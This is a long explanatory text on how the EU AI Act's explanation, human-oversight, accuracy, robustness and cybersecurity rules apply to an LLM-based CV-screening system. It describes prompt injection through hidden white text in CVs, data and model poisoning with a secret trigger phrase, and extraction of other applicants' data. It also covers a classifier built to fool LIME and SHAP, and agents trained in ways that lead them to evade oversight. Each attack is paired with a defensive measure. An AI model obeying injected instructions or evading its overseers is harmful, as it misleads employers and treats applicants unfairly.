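In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks found that adding realistic details to a hiring task, such as a description of the employer, led several leading models to favour Black over white candidates and women over men, with interview rates differing by up to 12%. Models could also infer race and gender from clues such as the name of a college, and their written reasoning showed no sign of the resulting bias.

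The first two experiments show that a model's explanation can leave out the factor that decided the result, and in a discrimination case that factor may be the one that matters. Both experiments used a planted influence, so their percentages do not measure how often explanations of ordinary CV scores are wrong.

Post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the model has given its output, can mislead. Two common methods, LIME and SHAP, vary the input many times and estimate how much each part contributes to the result. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Dylan Slack and colleagues built a classifier to defeat them. It discriminated by race on real data but not on the artificial inputs that the two methods generate, so the explanations attributed its decisions to harmless factors. Because a dishonest provider could do the same, an authority cannot treat a provider's explanation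 as proof.

Direct experiments are more reliable. Punzi and colleagues note that providers using an open model can also analyse how much each feature contributes. With a closed model, whose supplier withholds its internals, they can still run *ablation tests*, removing part of a CV and measuring how the score changes. The company runs a broader test on applicant 0427's CV, adding details as well as removing them. It scores each version 20 times and averages the scores, because a language model can score the same CV differently each time.

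| Version of the CV | Average score | Shortlisted (68 needed)? |
|---|---|---|
| As submitted | 61 | No |
| With one more language certificate | 63 | No |
| With 12 more months of experience | 65 | No |
| Without the employment gap | 70 | Yes |

When the company prompted the language model for an explanation, the model generated one stating that the applicant lacked leadership experience. The test shows that she would have reached the shortlist without the gap. Such a test can miss factors that matter only in combination, and it does not reveal the model's internal workings. But it measures the system's behaviour, which the model's explanation may not reflect.

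### The Court of Justice on explaining a score

In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on what a person can demand under the GDPR. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month after an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-scoring company, found her insufficiently creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet then gave her information suggesting that her credit standing was very good, and its only explanation was that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting".

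An Austrian court found that this explanation breached the GDPR, but the City of Vienna refused to enforce the ruling. The woman challenged that refusal in a second court, whose expert concluded that Dun & Bradstreet should disclose her data, the mathematical formula and the value it had assigned to each factor. The expert said the company should also list other scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the result. The second court asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR requires this much disclosure.

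Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions. The Court of Justice held that this is a genuine right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied, however complex the system is. The person must be able to understand which of her data the company used, because otherwise she cannot effectively contest the decision.

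The Court found that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. A formula might help an expert check the calculation, but most people could not tell from it what had counted against them. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell had proposed explanations of this kind in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2018). The results for applicant 0427 would fit this approach.

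The ruling also limits the use of trade secrets. A company that considers the information secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. The Court of Justice stressed in its press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) that national law cannot make it a rule to deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake. Companies therefore do not have to publish their formulas, but people may depend on an authority or a court to verify what they are told.

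### What a rejected applicant can demand

Article 86 of the AI Act provides a right to an explanation that is separate from the GDPR and applies to most Annex III systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the deployer's explanations of the system's role and the decision's main elements must be "clear and meaningful".

A useful letter to applicant 0427 would tell her that software scored her CV and nobody read it, that she received 61 points and needed 68, and that she would have received 70 without the gap in her employment. It would also give her evidence for a discrimination claim, so an employer has an incentive to write only that other candidates were a better match. The consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively,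 and the vaguer letter would not enable her to do that.

The employer has to write the letter, but it depends on the software company for the means to do so. The company should therefore build the test into the product, keep old versions available for as long as applicants can bring claims, and give recruiters a plain-language template. Article 13 does not clearly require any of this. It links transparency to the duties in Section 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, and Article 86 is in a different chapter. A provider might comply with Article 13 and still leave the employer unable to explain a decision, so the employer should require these features in its purchase contract.

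How much Article 86 adds to the GDPR is uncertain, because it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right (Article 86(3)). The GDPR's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example of a fully automated decision. In *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), the Court of Justice held that calculating a score can itself be such a decision if another company draws strongly on the score. Applicant 0427, whose CV nobody opened, can therefore probably rely on the GDPR. Article 86 matters more for someone a recruiter interviewed and then rejected partly because of the score. According to a commentary published by AlgoSoc, however, the new right is likely to have limited practical impact because it remains secondary to the GDPR.

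Courts also have to decide whether the standard that *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* set for Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR applies to Article 86. The two provisions have similar wording and protect people in similar situations, but explaining the "main elements" of a decision could require less than explaining the procedure and principles behind it. Article 86(2) also permits exceptions in EU or national law, and it is unclear how far member states may use them to protect trade secrets. Penalties are another weakness. The Act's list of fines covers deployers' duties under Article 26 but not Article 86, so any penalty would depend on national law.

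Even the date on which the Article 86 right begins to apply is open to argument. The 2026 amendment postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the chapter on high-risk systems but not the chapter that contains Article 86. On a literal reading, the right has applied since 2 August 2026. An employer can reply that no system counts as high-risk under Annex III until the classification rules apply in December 2027. The employer's duty to tell applicants about the system also starts only in December 2027, so many would not know they had anything to ask about. Until a court settles the question, an applicant is safer relying on the GDPR where it covers her case.

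## Human oversight

Article 14 of the AI Act will require providers to design a high-risk system so that people can supervise it and correct its mistakes while it runs. The article does not require a person to read every CV, and according to the log, nobody opened applicant 0427's. The value of oversight in hiring therefore depends heavily on which CVs a recruiter sees, and when.

### What Article 14 requires

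Article 14, whose wording the 2026 amendment left unchanged, requires that people can "effectively" oversee the system (European Commission, *Article 14*). Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the provider has met the other essential requirements. It must also be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Recruitment software that sends rejections by itself therefore needs closer supervision than software that sorts CVs for a recruiter who reads them all.

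The provider can meet the duty in two ways, separately or together. It can build measures into the system where technically feasible, such as a button that moves a rejected applicant to the shortlist. It can also specify measures for the deployer to carry out, such as having a second recruiter review rejected CVs every week.

The Act does not define "effectively". Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the standard from Article 14's stated aim, so oversight measures must be able to reduce the risks. This is stricter than requiring a human presence. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) contrasts Article 14 with Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. An employer might try to escape the GDPR rule by having someone sign every rejection unread, although the *SCHUFA Holding* judgment makes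 this harder. Such a signature would not satisfy Article 14, because the person signing is not overseeing the system.

Article 14(5) adds a rule for remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified and confirmed it. If each checker confirms one false match in ten and they judge independently, both will confirm only one in 100. The second checker adds much less if she can see the first one's verdict, so the interface should hide it.

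EU or national law can waive the two-person check as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. A false match in these fields can deprive someone of their liberty. Laux (2023) observes in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* that the Commission's proposal gave no reason why biometric systems need two overseers.

### Five abilities and the design choices behind them

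Article 14(4) lists five things that the people assigned to oversight must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The company behind the CV-screening system turns each into a feature of the interface or the workflow.

| Ability | Choice in the CV-screening system |
|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | A monitoring page compares the vacancy's shortlisting rates and parser failures with the company's test results and flags large differences |
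| (b) Remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on output, known as automation bias | Training includes CVs that the system scored wrongly, and recruiters learn how many of them they missed |
| (c) Interpret the output correctly | Each score appears next to the score needed, with the CV passages behind each finding |
| (d) Disregard, override or reverse the output | A recruiter can open any rejected CV and add anyone to the shortlist or remove them |
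| (e) Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | A stop button halts scoring for the vacancy and holds back all rejection letters |

The company asks recruiters to give their reasons in one sentence whether they agree or disagree with the system's score. If they had to justify only overrides, agreeing would be easier. Sterz and colleagues warn that overseers who have to file a report after an override may leave a bad output alone.

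The stop button needs a defined safe state. If the software stopped scoring after queuing 820 rejection letters, the letters would still go out.

Sterz and colleagues also note that Article 14(4) covers the interpretation of a system's output but does not mention its input. An overseer who saw only scores could not have discovered that the recruiter required "no gaps in employment". The company now displays the job requirements beside each score and shows whether the parser kept the applicant's employment dates.

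### Where the recruiter enters the process

One of Punzi and colleagues' guiding questions is at what stage oversight takes place. In the employer's round, oversight began only after the software had finished the shortlist. The recruiter read the 180 shortlisted CVs and could remove the 36 unqualified people. She never saw the 216 qualified people the system had left out, so her power to override it could not help them. She could open their files, but she had no reason to pick any particular one from the 820 left off the shortlist.

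Other designs show her some of those files. Suppose that reading a CV takes three minutes and that 160 of the 820 rejected applicants had a career break, including the 48 qualified ones.

| Design | CVs read | Hours | Qualified people left out whose CVs she reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortlist only | 180 | 9 | 0 of 216 |
| Shortlist and a random tenth of rejected CVs | 262 | 13 | about 22 |
| Shortlist and every rejected CV with a career break | 340 | 17 | 48 |
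| A random tenth of all CVs before seeing any scores, then the rest of the shortlist | 262 | 13 | about 22 |
| Every CV before seeing any scores | 1,000 | 50 | 216 |

The random sample of rejected CVs helps few people directly, but it lets the employer estimate how many qualified people the system left out. With a sample of 82, the employer could say with 95% confidence that the number was between about 140 and 290. The employer probably could not tell why they were left out, because the sample would contain only about five qualified people with a career break. If 20 employers reported totals from similar rounds, the company would have nearly 100 such cases and could see the pattern.

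Reading every rejected CV with a career break finds all 48 qualified people in that group. This works only if someone already suspects that the system treats that group badly, so it can supplement random sampling but not replace it.

In the last two designs, the recruiter records her own view of a CV before the software reveals its score. In one, she does this for a tenth of all applicants, which takes no more reading than sampling the rejected CVs. She also does not know whom the system rejected, which helps because a recruiter who opens a file marked "rejected, 61 points" may look for reasons to agree. In the other, she does this for every CV, so a person assesses every applicant, but the employer saves no reading time and has little reason to buy the software.

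Each qualified person found also needs a place on the shortlist. Removing the 36 unqualified people makes room for the 22 or so whom a random sample would find, but not for all 48 people with career breaks, so the employer would have to lengthen the list or drop others.

Some experimental evidence supports having people make their own judgment before they see the AI's. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested designs that made people think before relying on an AI's suggestion, for instance by having them decide first or wait for the suggestion. Among the 199 participants, those who used these designs followed wrong suggestions less often than those who received the suggestion with an explanation. Participants also liked the most effective designs least, which gives a company that sells to recruiters a commercial reason to leave them out.

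### How people respond to AI recommendations

Researchers documented automation bias long ago in fields such as aviation. It becomes more likely when a system is usually right, because checking then rarely reveals an error, and overseers who find no errors for a long time can develop what psychologists call "learned carelessness". Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They question why it names only this one, since people also show *algorithm aversion*, the opposite tendency to reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

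Scientists at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, tested both tendencies in a hiring task. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the experiment. The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany as "applicants", who had five minutes to add up as many sets of four numbers as they could and also played a lending game. The researchers used the results to train two kinds of model. A "generic" model took account of gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans. A "fair" model used only age, education, income and an interview score.

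In summer 2023, 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals chose between applicants in 12 pairs. Of the professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 received recommendations from a fair model and 477 from a generic one. The researchers told those who received recommendations which kind of model they had, and that relying on the generic one could lead them to discriminate. They also paid all the professionals according to how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

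Professionals who decided alone favoured women and Germans. With the fair model, the preference for women disappeared, but the bias by nationality remained. With the generic model, the professionals discriminated against women and against Italians. They followed the discriminatory advice as readily as the fair advice, despite the warning.

Gaudeul and colleagues interpret their results as algorithm aversion, because the professionals followed the models only weakly. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most of them would have earned more by always following the model. Even this weak influence reversed the direction of the gender bias, so an employer cannot infer from frequent overrides that its recruiters are filtering out discrimination. Some overrides also introduced discrimination, because the professionals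 partly replaced the fair model's advice with their own preferences.

The task was artificial because adding numbers is a poor substitute for a job, and choosing between two people differs from reviewing a shortlist. However, the follow-up interviews with 13 participants are informative about real workplaces. These participants put their company's interests above their own view of fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation.

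People followed a biased system much more closely in a 2025 experiment at the University of Washington. Kyra Wilson and colleagues report in *No Thoughts Just AI* that 528 participants screened CVs for 16 occupations with simulated AI advice. Without advice, or with unbiased advice, they chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, participants favoured the same group in up to 90% of cases. The result may differ from the European one because the candidates were similarly qualified, so the recommendation could settle an otherwise even choice. Many shortlisting decisions near the pass mark also involve similarly qualified candidates.

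Similar problems occur in other fields. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which risk scores did not make people's decisions more accurate and sometimes widened racial disparities, and another in which dermatologists became less accurate after seeing an AI's wrong answer. Explanations do not reliably help. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* reports an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

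Oversight can also succeed. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had produced wrong risk scores. Call workers were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones, even though overriding some recommendations required a supervisor's approval. The workers had their own information about each family. A recruiter who reads the original CV before the score, rather than only a summary produced by the same software, is in a similar position.

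### Whether oversight rules legitimise flawed systems

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policies from around the world and finds two flaws. First, people mostly cannot provide the oversight the policies expect of them. Second, allowing a questionable algorithm because a person will supervise it therefore gives the public a false sense of security, and the algorithm goes into use without being fixed. When something goes wrong, the vendor and the agency can blame the employee who was supposed to catch the mistake.

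Green proposes *institutional oversight* instead. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its planned human oversight works. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could not adopt the algorithm without democratic approval.

This criticism applies less to the AI Act than to a law that relies on oversight alone, because Article 9(5) requires the provider to reduce risks through design first. But Article 14(2) gives overseers a particular role in dealing with the risks that remain after other measures. A company that has found no technical fix for how its system treats career breaks can write "the recruiter will check" in its risk file. Green describes this move, and Article 14 does not expressly require the company to prove that recruiters catch the errors.

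Sterz and colleagues accept that overseers often fail but think it too early to give up on them. In their view, an overseer is effective only if four conditions hold:

- *Causal power*: she can change the system's behaviour or its effects.
- *Epistemic access*: she knows enough about the situation, including which action would reduce the risk.
- *Self-control*: she can decide on that action and carry it out, which fatigue or boredom may prevent.
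- *Fitting intentions*: she wants to reduce the risk.

The first three conditions also make a person morally responsible for the result, so the account partly addresses Green's worry about blame. The recruiter who saw only the shortlist had no practical power over the 216 people left off it and did not know who they were. On this view, she was not responsible for their rejection, and the employer or the software company cannot excuse itself by blaming her. Sterz et al. caution that legal responsibility may follow different rules.

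Article 14 covers the first two conditions fairly well but hardly addresses intentions. Hiring creates a conflict of intentions that no interface can remove. A personnel manager wants to invite the best candidates, while an overseer has to prevent unfairness, and these aims conflict if the only remedy is to invite someone who appears less suitable. TechDispatch (2025), a publication of the European Data Protection Supervisor, lists "fitting intentions" among the things that organisations wrongly assume their operators have.

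Laux addresses such conflicts by building distrust of overseers into the organisation, much as constitutions divide power because officials may misuse it. *First-degree* overseers take part in the decision, like the recruiter who chooses from the shortlist. *Second-degree* overseers review decisions afterwards, like an auditor who reads logs and rejected files. Either may lack competence or have the wrong incentives. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* goes further and excludes from the role of overseer anyone whose judgement is a necessary part of the decision. An employer that took this view would need someone other than the recruiter as its overseer.

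Laux proposes six principles: justification, periodical mandates, collective decisions, limited competence of institutions, justiciability and accountability, and transparency. An organisation would follow the justification principle by testing whether its overseers perform well, as Green also demands. It would follow the periodical mandates principle by rotating outside auditors, who might otherwise be lenient with a client to win the next contract. However, a new auditor knows the system less well. The principles are meant mainly for public bodies, but an employer could apply several of them by having two people from outside the recruiting team review a sample of rejected CVs each quarter.

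Both replies improve on simply requiring human involvement, but neither meets Green's demand for evidence. Sterz and her co-authors define effective oversight and leave open how often a workplace can achieve it at a reasonable cost. Laux admits that evidence is hard to produce when people disagree about what outcome is fair. It is easier to produce for plain errors, such as the parser failing to read a nurse's registration, so an employer can start by testing whether its overseers catch those.

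### Agents that act faster than people can review

The CV-screening system produces a score and does nothing more until a person acts on it. AI agents carry out multi-step tasks using other software, and they may act before a person has checked their work. The company's next product might be, for example, an agent that asks applicants for missing certificates, books interviews and sends rejections.

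Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, point out that an agent that retrieves information, scores a risk and makes a recommendation in under two seconds works faster than any person can review. They sort an agent's actions into three modes of oversight. For irreversible actions, the agent pauses until a person approves. For reversible actions of moderate risk, it acts at once and a person reviews the action within a set time. In the remaining cases, it works alone and people check a random sample of its actions.

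In the hiring product, reviewers would approve rejections before they take effect, review interview bookings afterwards, and check a sample of requests for certificates. The sample size depends on the error rate the company needs to detect. If a share *p* of the agent's actions is wrong, the chance of finding at least one error among *n* sampled actions is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. To have a 95% chance of finding an error when 1% of actions are wrong, reviewers need to check 299 actions, which takes about 15 hours at three minutes each. If 5% are wrong, 59 actions are enough.

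Approval in advance can overload reviewers. If the agent submits 820 rejections on Monday morning, a careful reviewer needs 41 hours to read the CVs, and a hurried one will approve them unread. Paul and Nandy therefore also compare the reviewers' capacity with the length of the queue. They evaluated their framework on a chatbot and a content generator by comparing its findings with a manual compliance audit. This shows that software can check for the required controls, but reviewers who have those controls may still miss an agent's mistakes.

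*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues for oversight that anticipates an agent's actions as well as reacting to them. For example, a person could approve the hiring agent's rules for rejecting applicants before the agent applies them. The paper argues that if reaction alone is too slow to be effective, Article 14 obliges providers to design for anticipation too.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) warns that some training methods can produce agents that act to avoid oversight even when their instructions forbid it. It concludes that people need to match the form of oversight to each action, and that no existing software for controlling agents at runtime does this adequately. The planned standard EN 18229-1 will have to address both problems.

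### What a provider can design in

Article 14 places its duties on the provider, but the provider does not employ the overseers. Laux and Ruschemeier show that this division fits the causes of automation bias badly. The provider controls the interface and instructions, while the deployer controls workload, training, working conditions and the consequences an employee faces for disagreeing with the software. Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign competent overseers but does not mention automation bias.

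Some design features can affect how the recruiter works. The provider could withhold the shortlist until she has reviewed the sample of rejected CVs. But if her manager allows her three hours for the whole vacancy, she could still click through 82 CVs in five minutes. Time stamps would show that she spent less than four seconds on each, and Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts could use such records as signs of inattention. The provider can therefore make poor oversight visible, but it cannot give the recruiter more time. Similarly, according to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), designers may be unable to stop people with conflicting interests from overseeing badly, but they can make the work more motivating.

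How far the provider is responsible for this depends on how one reads the duty to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier want measures that make the bias less likely, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. They reject the reading that a provider need only notify overseers with an on-screen warning. They concede that enforcement would be hard, because one bad decision rarely proves automation bias, and in questions of fairness there may be no agreed correct answer to compare it with. Stronger measures could also push overseers into rejecting good advice, which the European experiment suggests is a real danger.

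Article 14(1) requires that people "can" effectively oversee a system. This wording suggests that the provider should be responsible for ensuring that ordinary recruiters can oversee the system under stated conditions, and the deployer for supplying those conditions. The provider would then have to specify in its instructions how many hours a recruiter needs for each 100 CVs, and test its design at that pace.

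*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains that traditional compliance tests cannot easily handle requirements like this, because such requirements depend on what overseers understand and notice. The company could still run a trial with people. It could plant ten wrongly rejected CVs among 100, give all 100 to recruiters from typical customers, and count how many of the ten rejections they overturn with three minutes per CV and with one. If they overturn most of the ten only at the slower pace, the company cannot also advertise the product to employers as a way to screen a CV in a minute.

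## Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

Human oversight catches only some of a system's errors, so the number of errors still matters. Article 15 of the AI Act will require high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in these respects throughout their lifecycle. The provider must declare the system's accuracy levels and the metrics used in the instructions for use. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) divides the article into eight requirements, six of which concern the system's own properties and none of which contains a number.

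### Three terms the Act does not define

In machine learning, *accuracy* usually means the share of correct outputs. Article 15(3) refers to "relevant accuracy metrics" in the plural, which suggests that the legal term also covers other measures, such as the share of qualified applicants a system finds.

*Robustness*, in Article 15(4), is resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its environment. *Cybersecurity*, in Article 15(5), is resilience to unauthorised third parties who exploit vulnerabilities to change a system's use, outputs or performance. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) distinguishes the two by cause. Robustness deals with unintended disruptions, such as a badly scanned CV, and cybersecurity with deliberate ones, such as a CV written to trick the software.

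Unlike the Act, many engineers use "robustness" for resistance to both ordinary faults and attacks, and call resistance to attacks "adversarial robustness". Some legal writing also uses "robustness" to cover attacks. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes robustness under Article 15 as the ability to keep working as intended when people deliberately try to subvert a system's safeguards. A manager who orders a "robustness test" may therefore receive a report on attacks that leaves out ordinary faults.

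Nolte and colleagues also point out that Article 15 applies to the whole system, while most machine-learning research tests a model alone. If the parser mixes up the two columns of a CV, the system fails even if the language model works correctly. Conversely, a good filter can protect a system whose model is easy to trick.

Even the legal line between robustness and cybersecurity is hard to apply to a single CV. One applicant might download a template without noticing that it contains invisible keywords, and another might insert the same keywords on purpose. The first case concerns robustness, for which the system must be "as resilient as possible". The second concerns cybersecurity, for which the measures must be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". Read literally, the Act requires more protection against accidents than against attacks, which the legislature can hardly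 have intended. The company cannot tell the two applicants apart, so its design has to satisfy both requirements.

### How accurate the CV-screening system is

In the employer's round, the system shortlisted 144 qualified applicants and left out 604 unqualified ones. It was right about 748 of the 1,000 applicants, an accuracy of 74.8%. If the round is representative of the system's work, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.748 × 0.252 / 1,000), or about 2.7 percentage points.

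That figure means little without a comparison.

| Method | Correct decisions | Qualified people found | Share of shortlist that is qualified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortlist nobody | 640 (64%) | 0 of 360 | No shortlist |
| Draw 180 names at random | about 590 (59%) | about 65 (18%) | 36% |
| The CV-screening system | 748 (74.8%) | 144 (40%) | 80% |
| Perfect ranking with 180 places | 820 (82%) | 180 (50%) | 100% |

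Software that rejected every applicant would be correct 64% of the time, but it would be useless. Whenever most applicants are unqualified, a system can gain accuracy by rejecting people. The system's accuracy is also higher for women (316 of 400, or 79%) than for men (432 of 600, or 72%), although it finds 40% of the qualified applicants of each sex, because a smaller share of the women are qualified and rejecting them is more often correct.

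The figures are less certain for smaller groups. The 40% rate for women is based on 120 qualified women and has a margin of about nine points, so the true rate could be from 31% to 49%. To reduce the margin to three points, the company would need data on about 1,020 qualified women. Article 15(3) does not expressly require providers to declare such margins. Bisconti and Galisai suggest that standards could require confidence intervals for safety-relevant metrics, which would stop a provider from presenting a result from 120 people as exact.

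### Why the choice of metric is also a legal choice

Suppose the company also offers a longer shortlist of 300 people, of whom 195 are qualified. Accuracy falls to 73%, and precision, the qualified share of the shortlist, falls from 80% to 65%. But the system finds 54% of the qualified applicants instead of 40%. At three minutes per CV, the recruiter spends six more hours reading a shortlist that includes 51 more qualified people.

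A company that optimises accuracy or precision will choose the short list, while one that optimises the share of qualified people found will choose the long one. The employer bears the loss when an unqualified person is shortlisted, but when a qualified person is left off, that person bears most of it. The choice of metric therefore determines whose losses count. The Act is supposed to protect applicants' fundamental rights, but it leaves this choice to the provider, as Nolte and colleagues observe.

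The provider's freedom has limits. Article 13 requires the instructions to be complete and correct. A brochure that described the system only as "75% accurate" would be truthful but omit the 216 qualified people the system missed. A market surveillance authority could reasonably argue that accuracy alone is not a "relevant" metric for a tool meant to find suitable applicants. The choice among fairness measures raises the same problem.

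The Act also sets no threshold. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) criticises Article 15 for providing no parameters, metrics or acceptable levels for robustness. The appropriate level depends on the system's intended purpose and, under Article 8, on the state of the art, so a level that is acceptable in 2027 may be too low a few years later.

Paul and Nandy propose that providers derive a robustness threshold from their own documented baseline and a minimum based on the state of the art, and record the reasons with every test result. An auditor can then see and challenge the choice. But a provider can still choose a convenient baseline. The company could compare its 40% with an old keyword search that found 30%, or with the 50% that a perfect ranking would find. The law sets no figure, so an authority that considered 40% too low would have to explain why without one.

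### Faults and feedback loops

Article 15(4) mentions technical redundancy, including backup and fail-safe plans, as a way to achieve robustness. Buscemi and colleagues list checks an assessor could use: stress tests with extreme loads and unusual inputs, deliberately introduced faults, monitoring for changes in the data, and a way to hand control to a person when the system fails.

Redundancy can conflict with consistency. If the language model's servers failed halfway through a vacancy, the company could keep the service running by switching to another supplier's model, but 500 applicants would then have scores from one model and 500 from another. Instead, the company pauses the vacancy and rescores everyone if it has to change models.

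The same paragraph covers systems that continue to learn after sale. The provider must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. Learning from employers' choices creates this risk because the data leave out the good applicants the system didn't shortlist. In the employer's round, 17% of all qualified applicants had a career break, but only 8% of the qualified people on the shortlist did. A system that kept learning from such shortlists would treat good applicants with career breaks as about half as common as they are, and would shortlist even fewer of them.

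The company avoids this by keeping the scoring fixed between releases. But a provider could retrain its system on employers' choices every week, release each result as a new version, and create the same loop while arguing that its system does not "continue to learn". A court that looked at the rule's purpose would probably reject that argument.

### Attacks on AI systems

Ordinary security measures, such as passwords and encryption, also protect AI systems. Article 15(5) requires further measures, "where appropriate", against attacks that exploit how AI works.

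| Attack | How it could affect the CV-screening system | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning: manipulating training data | Someone plants texts that praise graduates of one college where the model's developer collects data | Ask the developer about its controls; compare scores after changing only the college |
| Model poisoning: manipulating a pre-trained component used in training | The developer builds on a component in which a secret phrase raises the score | Check the component's origin; test the system with unusual phrases |
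| Adversarial example: input designed to cause a mistake | An applicant hides instructions or keywords in a CV | Read only the visible text; flag CVs that contain hidden text |
| Confidentiality attack: extracting secret information | Text in a CV makes the model reveal another applicant's details | Process each CV separately, without access to other files |

The article also mentions "model flaws", a vague term that overlaps with robustness. The sensible reading of its protection against "unauthorised third parties" is that it covers an applicant who manipulates her score through her CV, because she is authorised to upload the CV only to apply for the job. A recruiter who changes the job requirements to favour a friend is harder to fit under this paragraph, so the company should treat that case as foreseeable misuse under Article 9.

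### Why language models strain these requirements

Because a language model can score the same CV differently each time, chance can decide a borderline case. Suppose an applicant needs a score of 68 to be shortlisted, and her scores are normally distributed with a mean of 67 and a standard deviation of two points. She has a 31% chance of being shortlisted in a single run. If the company averages 20 independent runs, her chance falls to about 1%, but the computing costs are 20 times as high.

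Bisconti and Galisai explain that engineers can make a model's output repeatable by fixing its random settings and software versions, but that this often fails to reproduce the conditions of real use. They would therefore count a system as reproducible if its measured properties stayed stable under controlled variation, even if its outputs were not identical.

Auditors could work with this definition, but it protects average performance better than individual results. In two runs on the same 1,000 CVs, the system could find 144 qualified people each time, yet the second run could replace 20 of those found in the first with 20 other qualified people. Its declared accuracy would be stable, but the results of those 40 people would depend on chance. Whether this violates the duty to perform "consistently" is open because, as Nolte and colleagues note, the Act does not define the word. In hiring,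 there is a good case for applying the duty to individual results as well, since each applicant has her own right to equal treatment.

*Prompt injection* is an attack particular to language models, in which someone hides instructions in the text the model processes. For example, a job applicant can add white text to the white background of her CV telling the software to give her the highest score. The model may follow this instruction because it receives the company's instructions and the CV as one stretch of text.

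Suppose the company hides such instructions in 200 CVs from unqualified people, and none reaches the shortlist. By a common statistical rule, the upper 95% confidence limit for the failure rate is then about 3/200, or 1.5%. This limit applies only to the kinds of instruction the company tried. A measured failure rate predicts ordinary faults, such as coffee stains, much better than attacks, because applicants can adapt to the company's defences by trying new wordings and sharing the one that works. Paul and Nandy's framework reports results separately for each class of attack, so that a good average cannot conceal one attack that always succeeds.

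The system can also change without any action by the company. Punzi and colleagues warn that a supplier's updates, outages or changes in output behaviour can lead to unfair or wrong scores, and they suggest version control, fallback mechanisms and monitoring for unusual output. Accuracy can also fall without a change to the model. Paul and Nandy describe a credit-advice chatbot whose rate of false statements rises from 4% to 9% after its operator updates the documents it searches.

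The company therefore uses a fixed version of the model, and its contract requires the supplier to give notice before withdrawing that version. The company also tests the system regularly on CVs with known labels. If it drew a new sample each time, it would need about 580 qualified CVs for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 40% to 35% in the share of qualified applicants the system finds. It would need fewer if it reused the same CVs, but the developers might then gradually tune the system to them. An update may also require a new conformity assessment, but that is a separate legal question.

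### Unfinished standards

European standards are supposed to make these requirements more concrete, but work on those for accuracy and robustness has barely begun. CEN and CENELEC originally planned to cover both in part 2 of EN 18229, a series on AI trustworthiness. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* now lists part 2 as "Transparency", a subject first planned for part 1. According to DIN, accuracy has moved to a new part 4 (*AI trustworthiness framework*) and robustness to part 5. Both projects started on 4 August 2026, 16 months before the rules for hiring tools take effect.

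The cybersecurity standard is further along. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* shows that the draft went to public enquiry in May 2026 and gives 12 January 2027 as its publication date. The standard is meant to provide objective criteria for whether a security measure achieves its goal. ETSI, another European standards body, published EN 304 223 on baseline AI security in 2025. It sets out 13 principles across five phases of a system's life, according to *Auto-ART* (2026). The quality management standard that the Commission has already cited gives no presumption of conformity with Article 15.

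According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 77*, a high-risk system covered by the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, can also show compliance with the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements by meeting that law's essential requirements. This does not extend to accuracy or robustness, and a company that offers its software purely as an online service may fall outside the Cyber Resilience Act. Standards for that law are only starting to appear. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* announced the first one on 18 November 2026.

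### COMPL-AI

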